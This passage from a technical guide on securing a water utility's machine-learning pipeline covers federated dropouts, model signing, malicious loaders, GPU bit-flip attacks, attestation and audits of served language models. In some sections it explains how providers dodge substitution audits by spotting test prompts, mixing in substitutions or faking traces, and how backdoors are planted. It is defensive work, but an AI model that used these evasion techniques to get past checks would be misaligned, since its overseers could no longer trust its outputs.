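It should also record, for each station and round, whether the server invited the station, whether the model reached it and whether an update came back. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends tracking dropouts over time to see whether particular devices disappear at crucial stages of training. The record should separate failed downloads from failed uploads, because *Keep It Simple* (2023) found that devices that failed to receive the model hurt accuracy more than devices that failed to send their updates.

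If a station normally misses 5% of rounds and its failures are independent, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times. Real outages last for hours, so the company should compare each gap with the station's history. The record also has to show what data is missing. Suppose stations 4 and 12 hold 120 of the 200 contaminated readings. If both drop out, 90% of the stations still take part, but only 40% of the contaminated readings are used in training.

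The company must also decide what the server does when an update is missing. In synchronous training, the server waits for every device it selected, so a single blocked station can halt training. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) calls this the predominant setting on mobile and edge devices. Sabo and colleagues set their server to continue without the missing devices, which keeps training going but hides the loss. A compromise is to wait until a deadline and then continue only if at least 16 stations, together holding at least 80% of the contaminated readings, have replied. An attacker who blocked enough stations could still halt training, but the company would know and could keep using the previous model.

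*MimiC* (2023) tries to correct for missing devices by using information from earlier rounds to adjust the updates that arrive. Its proof of convergence covers devices that drop out in a probabilistic pattern, which may not describe an attacker who blocks the same two stations every time. MimiC also can't supply what a blocked station would have learned from new readings. It is better to get the real update through another network or, as Severi and colleagues suggest, to recruit more devices that hold data from the affected class.

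### Hidden updates can't be inspected

Updates can reveal private training data, so some systems hide them from the server. In private aggregation, also called secure aggregation, the server can recover only their sum. Suppose station A's update is 1.0 and station B's is 2.0, and they secretly agree on the random number 37.2. A adds it and sends 38.2, while B subtracts it and sends −35.2. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they still add up to 3.0.

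When individual updates are hidden, the server can't compute their median or run Krum on them. If nine stations send 1.0 and one forges −50, the server can recover only the total, −41. It can't clip the updates either, so each station has to clip its own and prove that it did. The 93% that Severi and colleagues report for private aggregation therefore depends on enforcement of the clipping limit. On one of the digit classes, hiding the individual updates reduced the accuracy of the combined defence from 94% to 84%.

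Private aggregation also has to handle dropouts, because a missing station leaves its random numbers in the sum. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a protocol in which chosen devices help the server recover the result when others stop responding. The sum is then correct for the updates that arrived, but it doesn't include the missing station's data.

The server can still check for dropped updates by measuring the shared model's accuracy on each class and tracking which stations replied. It mainly loses the ability to find forged updates.

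One compromise is to hide updates only within small groups. With five groups of four stations, the server could take the median of the five group averages. One forged update can spoil a whole group, so this tolerates only two dishonest stations in the worst case, compared with nine for a median of all 20 updates. Each station's privacy also depends on just three others. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) presents a method that combines private aggregation with protection against malicious devices. In tests on small photographs, it was about as robust as the methods it was compared with, whether the data was spread evenly or unevenly across devices.

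The water company doesn't need to hide its stations' updates from itself, so it should leave private aggregation off and inspect each update. If its links can carry the readings, collecting them centrally would be better still, because the company could request missing batches again and test each station's data directly.

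## Verifying a model file before loading it

An engineer at the water company downloads the starting model from a public hub, and each field device later downloads the model that the company trained from it. An attacker who replaces either file controls the classifier without altering any readings. The company can detect the replacement by checking the file's digital signature, if it decided beforehand whose signature to accept.

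### From the publisher's name to a loaded model

Suppose that Aqualab, an imaginary publisher, made the starting model. The engineer's procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the signer. The company writes down which Aqualab account it accepts and which login service vouches for that account. It should get the account name from Aqualab's website or a contract, because an attacker who controls the model's page on the hub can change the name there.
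2. Download the model and its signature file to a folder where no program opens new files automatically.
3. Check that the signature is valid and that the signer is the one from step 1.
4. Hash every file and compare the results with the signed manifest.
5. Refuse the model if a listed file is missing or if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list.
6. Load the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also puts the signer's identity before the file hashes. An attacker can produce a valid signature by signing a doctored model with their own account, so a program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the model. A program that also checks the account name will still accept the model if the engineer copied the expected name from the downloaded signature file.

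In this example, the engineer should refuse the whole model for any one of the last three rows.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 9f3c… | 9f3c… | Matches |
| `config.json` | 41ab… | 77d0… | Changed |
| `scaling.json` | e210… | No file | Missing |
| `loader.py` | Not listed | c5e8… | Added |

Step 5 is easy to forget, because a program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will miss `loader.py`, which isn't listed. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads with unlisted files, and the company's own check should do the same.

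### The OpenSSF signature format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a common format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file that accompanies the model. This file contains the hash of every file in the model, optional notes and one signature over the whole list. Signing doesn't change the model files, so the format works with any type of model.

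One signature over the whole list is safer than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the parameters from version 3 with the settings from version 2, and every file would still pass verification. CoSAI recommends a single hash for a small model, one hash per file for a larger model, and hashes of parts of files for the largest models.

Hubs often offer the same model in several file formats, and a separate hash for each file lets a user check only the format they need. The company's policy should then list the required files, so that verification fails if one is missing.

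Aqualab's signature no longer matches the model once the company trains it further, because training changes the parameters. The company therefore has to sign its own version before sending it to the field devices. CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also advises adding a second signature on publication.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

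A signer who keeps a private key for years may lose it to a thief. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this risk by tying each signature to an account.

1. Aqualab's training program logs in, either with a developer's account or with one that belongs to the automated workflow.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate for that account, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
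3. The program signs the manifest. The signature and certificate go into a public append-only log.
4. Aqualab uploads the model with its signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

A user can check the signature years later, even after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that Aqualab signed while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this route for every machine-learning pipeline. If a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log makes the release visible, but someone at Aqualab still has to watch for entries that nobody there can explain. *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop such releases, which is a little too strong.

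The OMS format also supports keys and certificates that owners manage themselves.

| Method | What the verifier needs | If an attacker steals the key or account |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The expected account and login service, and trust in Sigstore's certificate authority and log | The attacker can sign until the publisher recovers the account, but each signature appears in the log |
| A key that the owner manages | The correct public key, from a trustworthy channel | The attacker can sign until every verifier stops accepting the key, and no public record shows it |
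| A self-signed certificate | The certificate, from a trustworthy channel, since no one else vouches for the name in it | Same as for a bare key |
| A private certificate authority | The authority's root certificate on every device | The authority can cancel that one certificate, but only devices that check for cancellations will notice |

The company has to verify the starting model with whichever method Aqualab chose. For its own model, a private certificate authority seems the better fit, because the company already controls every field device and can install the root certificate before sending a device out. A private authority would also keep each release out of a public log. An owner who wants a log without the publicity can run a private copy of Sigstore. Whoever keeps a long-lived key should store it in hardware that signs without releasing the key. The OpenSSF signing tool supports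 such hardware.

### What the hubs do

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model of its own published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 with an OMS signature, which made NGC the first major hub to sign models at scale. The claim doesn't cover models from other publishers.

In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reported that two other large hubs, Kaggle and Hugging Face, gave no indication that an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to release. Sigstore says its library makes it possible for both hubs to check signatures, which does not mean that they offer such checks. The company should look for a signature file with each model instead of relying on a hub's reputation.

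If there is no signature, the engineer can ask Aqualab for the hashes through another channel. If Aqualab doesn't provide them, the engineer can record the hashes of the copy the company tested and from then on accept only files that match. This catches later changes, but it won't detect tampering if the first download was already altered.

Some hubs may verify signatures for their users, and Sigstore lets users choose whether to rely on that or check for themselves. The water company's threat model includes an attacker on the hub, so the company has to check signatures itself. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, data sets or Spaces (hosted apps). A user with the publisher's signature could have checked a model without waiting for Hugging Face to investigate.

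CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model holds only for users who check the signature. Even then, the hub can withhold a new version or serve an old one.

### Checking at download and at each load

A field device may download a model in March and load it again when it restarts in October. If it checks the signature only in March, anyone who can write to its storage in between can replace the file. The attacker may be an insider. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged the company's internal models. CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading.

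If a program reads a model file once to hash it and again to load it, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads, even if the check happens just before loading. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. To prevent it, the program should read the file into memory once, then hash and load those same bytes.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs, aims to close the gap between checking a model file and using it, but its example program leaves that gap open by hashing the file and then reopening it from disk to load it. Unless the caller supplies signing keys, the program also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with anything. Anyone who adapts the example should correct both faults.

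The company can test a device by changing one byte of the stored model and restarting the device. The device should refuse the file, raise an alarm and go back to the last model that passed. The engineer should repeat the test with an extra file in the folder. Signature checks at loading can't detect changes to a model that is already in memory.

### What checking costs

Hashing a small model takes negligible time. The slowest hash that Gan and Ghodsi report took 26 seconds on a server's main processor (CPU) for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and about 8.6 gigabytes in size. At that speed, hashing a 50-megabyte water classifier would take 0.15 seconds. A field device with a tenth of the server's speed would take 1.5 seconds at each restart.

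Standard hashing works through a file from beginning to end, so extra processor cores don't speed it up, and owners of large models may be tempted to skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it. It divides the parameters into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

| What Gan and Ghodsi measured | Speed-up over a CPU |
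|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, using the SHA3 hash function | 269 times |
| Five models, using SHA-256 on the same GPU | 1.1 to 30 times |
| GPT2-XL, using SHA-256 on a data-centre GPU | 52 times |
| Authenticating data sets | Up to 180 times |
| Loading, checking and preparing images for training | Up to 27 times |
| Loading, checking and preparing text for training | Up to 10 times |

The figure of 269 overstates the gain for most owners. Modern CPUs have special instructions that compute SHA-256 quickly, so the GPU saves less time. Similarly, the 180-fold gain covers only authenticating the data, and training programs also spend time loading and preparing it.

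Sentry has two practical limits besides running only on NVIDIA hardware. First, it hashes the parameters in GPU memory, which gives a different result from hashing the file, so the publisher must have signed hashes computed in Sentry's way. Second, a program has to open the file to load the parameters into GPU memory, so if the file can run code when opened, that code runs before the check.

Sentry has an option to hash each layer of the model separately. If the water company retrains only the last layer, it can show that all the other layers still match the ones Aqualab signed.

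For data sets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records are in. Suppose three records have the hashes 412, 905 and 77, and the program adds them and keeps the last three digits. The result is 394 whichever record comes first. (Real lattice hashes are much longer and add up many small numbers separately.) The training program can therefore shuffle readings from 20 stations and keep a running sum for each station. The VAMP design, described earlier, can hash each minibatch, but only if the publisher knew the minibatch size in advance. Sentry avoids that restriction, but a station's sum is complete only after the program has gone through all the data, by which time the model has already trained on any altered readings. The owner would then have to discard that model or return to a copy saved before training.

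Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar design that should work on GPUs from several manufacturers. They say it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings, so only Sentry has measurements that an owner can plan with. A time of seconds is plausible, since copying 100 gigabytes to a GPU at the 32 gigabytes per second they cite takes about three seconds. The CPU baseline is less certain because they give conflicting figures for hashing. One is several minutes for 100 gigabytes, and the other is 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Their design also relies on hardware attestation that wasn't yet available for GPUs on Intel's platform.

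### Genuine signatures on harmful models

Aqualab could train a backdoor into its model or unknowingly use poisoned data, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Besides giving wrong answers, a compromised model can leak data. Gan and Ghodsi cite research in which a doctored starting model exposed the private data that its user later trained it on.

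Besides signing the files, a publisher can sign claims about which data it used and how the model scored on a test, and the company can refuse models without these claims. A dishonest publisher can still lie, but the signed claims will be evidence against it. For a small classifier, the surest remedy is to train it from random parameters using only the company's own readings. The company would lose some accuracy, which it can measure on its trusted set.

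An attacker who takes over Aqualab's signing account can get a fresh certificate from Sigstore and sign anything. Credentials do leak from hubs. Hugging Face once suspected that someone had accessed secrets belonging to some of its Spaces and revoked a number of access tokens (TechRadar, *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*). In July 2026, an intruder obtained several credentials that Hugging Face's services used, and the company advised users to replace their tokens.

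If the publisher signs with a different account, an attacker who steals its hub token may be able to upload a file but not sign it. The water company can also require two signatures, one from Aqualab's training workflow and one from its release manager, so that stealing one account isn't enough. It can wait a week before adopting a new version, to give Aqualab time to notice a strange entry in the log. It should make an exception for urgent fixes, after confirming them with Aqualab by phone.

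### Look-alike names, reused names and old versions

In 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's "privacy-filter" model into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name. Hive Security reports that it became the top trending repository within 18 hours, with over 244,000 downloads. Its `loader.py` script fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The number of victims is unknown, since a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the script. According to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, the security firm HiddenLayer traced the same loader to six more repositories under the account "anthfu", a name one letter different from that of a well-known developer, "antfu".

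The impostor could have signed all of these files, so a signature check would have protected only users who had specified OpenAI's account in advance. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* relays further advice to check the account's history, compare the repository's address with the one on the organisation's official page, and try unfamiliar code on an isolated machine.

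A reused name is harder to spot than a misspelled one. If Aqualab deletes its hub account and the hub lets someone else register the name, a program that downloads "aqualab/water-base" every night will fetch the newcomer's files from the old address. Hive Security lists this as namespace hijacking, one of the main attacks on model hubs. The company running the program can prevent it by keeping its own copy of the model and downloading any replacement by its exact hash instead of by name. Checking the signature also helps, because the newcomer doesn't control Aqualab's signing account. But if that account is an email address at a domain Aqualab has let expire, the attacker may be able to buy the domain and sign as Aqualab.

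Old versions of a model also pass verification, because their signatures stay valid. If version 3 misses a common solvent and version 4 fixes this, an attacker who controls the download link can keep sending version 3, and every hash will match. In June 2025, the OMS format had no standard field for the model's version, though Maruseac and colleagues planned to add such details.

Until a signed version number is available, the company can store the hash of the newest version it has accepted and refuse any file with an earlier signing date in the Sigstore log. For field devices, it can also sign a short notice every day, such as "version 4 is current until 8 October". A device that receives no valid notice for two days should raise an alarm, because someone may be blocking the update.

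### Files that run code when opened

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include calls to any function on the machine, so just loading a malicious pickle file can install software or steal passwords. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the parameters as plain numbers with a description of their layout. A safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model, but loading it doesn't run the publisher's code.

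A signature identifies who supplied the code but doesn't make it safe. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company can add to its policy. The water company should adopt this rule and turn off any setting that lets scripts supplied with a model run. If a useful model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer should check its signature before converting it, because the signature won't match the converted file. The engineer can then open the file on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access, convert it to safetensors, and have the company sign the result.

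Data sets need the same precautions. The Hugging Face intruder got in with a malicious data set that exploited two weaknesses, one in a loader that ran code from the data set and one in the handling of a configuration file. Both let the intruder run commands on a machine that processed uploads. From there, the intruder collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face has since fixed both weaknesses, but a company that processes outside data sets with its own scripts may have similar ones. It should run those scripts on a machine that holds no signing keys.

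## Checking that the running model is the one expected

A field device at the water company can load a correctly signed model and be running a different one an hour later, because faults and attackers can change the parameters in its memory. If a provider runs the model on its own computers, the company can't check the file and has to judge the model from its answers or from evidence the provider supplies.

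### One flipped bit

Many models store each parameter, or weight, as a 16-bit number. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the size as a power of two, and ten hold the mantissa, which fills in the value between one power of two and the next. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14. The format subtracts 15 to get the power of two, so the weight is 2⁻¹. If the first exponent bit flips to 1, the bits become 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

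In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured how such flips affect five image classifiers on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Before the flips, the models classified 57% to 80% of test images correctly.

| Bit that flips | What 0.5 would become | Measured effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | Fell to 0.12% or less in all five models |
| Seventh mantissa bit from the bottom | 0.53125 | Fell by at most 0.08 percentage points |
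| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50049 | Fell by at most 0.04 percentage points |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. But an attacker wouldn't need that many, because with one of the exponent flips, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

The attacker in these experiments ran programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the two other GPUs they tested. A field device that runs only the company's software is not exposed to this attack, although ordinary hardware faults can also flip bits. Accuracy near zero is easy to notice. Backdoors are a bigger worry, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used bit flips to plant them.

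### Error-correcting memory and weight checksums

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data. The usual design can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000, it used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. Lin and colleagues consider this overhead reasonable for stopping their attack. However, error correction is off by default on GPUs of this type, and some cloud providers let customers turn it off on rented GPUs, so the owner should check the setting on every machine.

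Error-correcting memory can "correct" data to a wrong value if three or more bits flip in one block. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory, though they did not attack a GPU with it switched on. Error correction also doesn't help if a program overwrites a weight, because the memory computes matching check bits for the new value.

A periodic checksum of the weights covers that case:

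1. The device verifies the signed file and loads the model.
2. It hashes the weights as they now stand in memory. This hash may differ from the file's, because loading can change the number format.
3. It sends the hash to the company's server, out of reach of an attacker on the device.
4. Every ten minutes it hashes the weights again and compares the results.
5. If they differ, it stops predicting, raises an alarm and reloads the signed file. The company then reviews every prediction since the last match.

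Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a defence that others have proposed, but they did not test them, so the processing time given here is an estimate. Hashing a 50-megabyte model takes 1.5 seconds at the speed assumed earlier for a slow field device, so a check every ten minutes would use 0.25% of the processor's time. The company's devices classify about 70 readings in total in ten minutes, and all of those could be wrong before a check detects that the model has changed.

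The checksum misses a change that someone reverses before the next check. It also misses faults outside the weights, such as errors in the intermediate results of a calculation. The device could also test the model every minute on 20 readings with known answers. This would reveal damage as severe as that from the exponent flips, but not a backdoor.

An attacker with full control of the device can defeat all of this by making it report the old hash forever.

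### Attestation

Attestation takes the report out of the hands of the software that an attacker may control. The processor runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine's software can't read or change, and the hardware signs a statement about what it loaded there. The details vary by manufacturer, but the exchange generally works like this:

1. The client sends a random number that it has never used before.
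2. The hardware hashes the software that it loads into the protected area, and that software hashes the model.
3. The hardware signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report contains the hashes, the client's random number and a public key for the connection.
4. The client checks the signature, the random number and the hashes. It then encrypts its requests so that only the holder of the matching private key, inside the protected area, can read them.

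The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The public key prevents it from showing a report from one machine and answering from another. The client also needs to know which hashes to expect. For the model, these can come from the publisher's signed files. For the serving software, someone has to inspect the code and publish its hash, because a program that secretly forwards requests elsewhere can still have a valid report. Cai, Shi and colleagues therefore argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the serving software has to be open source.

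In tests of a language model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, running with attestation reduced throughput by 15% for a single request. With 64 requests at a time, which is closer to how a provider works, throughput fell by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The wait for the first token grew by 9 to 16%. The larger obstacle is that providers must have suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation.

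NVIDIA's version also assigns whole GPUs to one customer, which, according to Lin and colleagues, rules out the shared memory their bit-flipping attack needs. But attestation describes what the machine loaded, so it can't detect every later change. Software also keeps its valid hash after someone discovers a security hole in it.

Physical access is a more serious weakness, because the provider owns the machine and can attach equipment to it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered attestation keys by intercepting the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any model. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest provider with its own server room. Cai and colleagues measured the speed of attestation but did not test attacks on it. A client who relies on attestation should ask who can open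 the machine and whether the manufacturer has withdrawn trust in that type of processor.

### What audits of served models have found

Suppose the water company pays a provider to run a large language model that drafts incident reports. The provider could save money by running a smaller model under the same name, or by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization). It might also send requests to another model when its machines are busy. A reseller between the company and the provider could do the same.

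*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published, some by about as much as a different model's would. The test can't identify the cause, which could have been quantization, a software error or something else. One of the paper's authors co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited. Together AI passed every test despite disclosing that it used quantization, so a pass may not show that a model is unmodified.

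The problem looks worse when access to a model is resold. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

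Fingerprinting sends carefully chosen questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 alarms. The test covered only three kinds of substitution, and the error rates could be higher for others.

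A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence. All three services' fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each service answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An identity check alone would have missed this gap, so the company should also test the served model on its own tasks.

### Why honest machines disagree

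Cai and colleagues tested the obvious check, which is to run the same model on the same question and see whether the answers match. They used two open models and 100 questions, with random word choice turned off. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and even one machine may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*,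 cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 runs, again with randomness off.

Every comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and the changes caused by quantization may fall within it. Cai and colleagues report that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test in its original form and 77.8% with 8-bit weights. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, switching to another legitimate program for running the same model changed the results about as much as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. They left that program out of their main range of acceptable behaviour, but a different client might reasonably include it. The water company should specify the number format and serving software in its contract, or it won't be able to tell whether a small difference is a breach.

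### Statistical tests on answers

The test by Gao and colleagues needs only text. The client sends the same prompts, with identical settings, to the provider and to a trusted reference, which can be the client's own copy of the weights or the official service. The client then counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose that two reference answers to a prompt match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the provider's answers, but a reference answer and a provider's answer match at only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the client pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 6 or more, the client concludes that the two sources differ.

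With about 250 answers from each source, the test detected a median of 77% of changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks, with a 5% false alarm rate. Auditing one endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The test did much worse when Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models with 8-bit weights, flagging them in fewer than 20% of trials and usually in close to 5%. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, it missed 19% of substitutions, while fingerprinting missed 5%.

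A dishonest provider can evade such tests in two main ways. It can recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model, so the company should draw its prompts from ordinary work instead of published benchmarks. It can also substitute the model only some of the time. When an 8-bit model answered 20% of requests, Cai and colleagues' test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged an honest service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of requests in such a mixture that another model answered.

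Simpler tests do worse. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from quantized ones, but the classifiers were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because the provider can set the answer. Some services return the probability of each token, which is a stronger signal if the client has the model's weights and can compute the expected probabilities for comparison, but the provider can stop returning them.

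### Recomputing an answer from a trace

A client with its own copy of the weights can check individual answers. It runs the question and the finished answer through the model together, which is faster than generating the answer because the GPU can process all the tokens at once. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a small trace, which the client compares with the results of its own run. For every 32 tokens, the trace records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions, packed into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

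The client counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent in its own calculation. The table gives the most extreme result in each group of tests.

| Provider's setup | Values with a different exponent |
|---|---|
| The right model on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| The right model with a hidden instruction added | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The check rejects an answer if more than 38 values differ, and it sets limits on smaller differences in the mantissa. It made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the same kind of measurements, so it is likely to make some errors in other settings. They acknowledge that 8-bit calculation is hard to tell from 16-bit unless the hardware and software match, and that slight retraining may go undetected.

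A provider can also get around the trace by writing the answer with a cheap model, running the finished text through the expected model and saving the trace from that run. The trace is genuine because the expected model did process the text, but it doesn't show which model generated the text.

Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by having the provider and the client start from the same random seed. To pick the next token, many serving programs add a random number to each candidate's score and take the highest total. With the same seed, both sides add the same numbers. Suppose "clean" scores 2.0 and "clear" scores 1.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the provider should write "clear". If it writes "clean" instead, the gap between the two totals is 0.4, far more than rounding would normally cause. The client averages these gaps over many tokens.

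Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The method separated 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the working memory to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard average of the gaps could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, though other ways of combining them could.

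This adds no work for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed from the client. If it doesn't, the client can send requests with randomness turned off and check those. A second version by Karvonen and colleagues uses a trace. It detects 4-bit models from only two tokens and sends 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It has the same loophole as TOPLOC, but a provider that exploited it would still have to run the right model over every answer, which removes much of the saving.

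These checks all require the model's weights, so for a closed model such as GPT-5, only its owner or an auditor with access could run them.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer. To check a proof, the client needs only the commitment and a program that checks proofs. Forging a proof is computationally infeasible if the method is sound. A dishonest provider could still commit to the wrong model, so the client also needs someone it trusts to confirm which model the commitment is for.

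Proofs are too slow to use with large models today. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, takes 986 seconds per token to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to check it. Karvonen and colleagues instead describe the 986 seconds as the time for the commitment and the 803 seconds as the time for the proof. Under either description, the 986-second step alone would take about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer. A more recent system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

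Proofs for smaller models can also be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier. At that speed, proving the predictions for one day of the water company's 10,000 daily readings would take 285 days. A much smaller classifier and a newer proof system might reduce that time, but the company can run its own classifier, so it doesn't need a proof.

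### How many answers to check

Recomputing every answer would mean running the model twice per request, so a client usually checks a random sample. Suppose another model answers 5% of requests, and each check always catches a substitution and never flags an answer from the expected model. One random check finds no substitution with a probability of 0.95, and 59 checks find none with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the client has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

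| Share of requests answered by another model | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers that are substituted and barely on the total number of requests, so 59 checks are enough for 10,000 requests or for a million. If each check catches only 80% of substitutions, the client needs 74. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 3% of honest answers, 59 checks on an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time. The client then has to test whether there are more alarms than errors alone would cause, which takes a larger sample.

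The provider must not be able to predict which answers the client will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used untrusted computers to help train a reasoning model, required a TOPLOC trace for every batch of answers. Checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than producing it, and checking only a random selection could reduce the work further. The computers' operators didn't know which batches would be checked and faced penalties for invalid ones, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them. Traces take little storage, about 16 kilobytes for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

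Random checks are good at finding a provider that cuts costs across many requests, but poor at finding an attacker who changes one important answer. If only one of 10,000 readings is falsely labelled "clean", 59 random checks have a 0.6% chance of including it. The water company should therefore run the contamination classifier on its own machines. If it pays a provider to run the classifier instead, it should recompute every prediction as it arrives, before anyone acts on it. The model is small enough for the company to recompute all 10,000 predictions every day.

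## Checking inputs before the model uses them

Even a genuine, well-trained model gives wrong answers if an attacker controls the readings it classifies. The company can first use cryptography to check very reliably that each live reading is recent, unaltered and from the station. It then has to judge whether the measurements are believable, which is much harder.

### Codes, counters and time limits

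A station could sign every live reading, but a message authentication code takes less computation, which suits a small battery-powered device. The station computes this short value from the message and a secret key that it shares with the server. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The server could also use the key to forge readings, so proving to an outside auditor who produced a reading requires a signature. Each station needs its own key, or an attacker who took the key from station 7 could imitate the other 19.

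Each message also needs a number so that the server can recognise a replay. *RFC 8613* (Selander, 2019) defines OSCORE, a security standard for small networked devices. The sender raises its number by one for each message, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen. OSCORE also protects the number itself, so an attacker can't renumber an old message.

Suppose station 7 sends messages 41 to 44, three minutes apart. An attacker on the link alters 41 and replaces 43 with a copy of 42.

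| Time | What arrives | Code | Number | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Message 41, with a changed conductivity value | Wrong | New | Rejects it |
| 10:03 | Message 42, intact | Valid | New | Accepts it |
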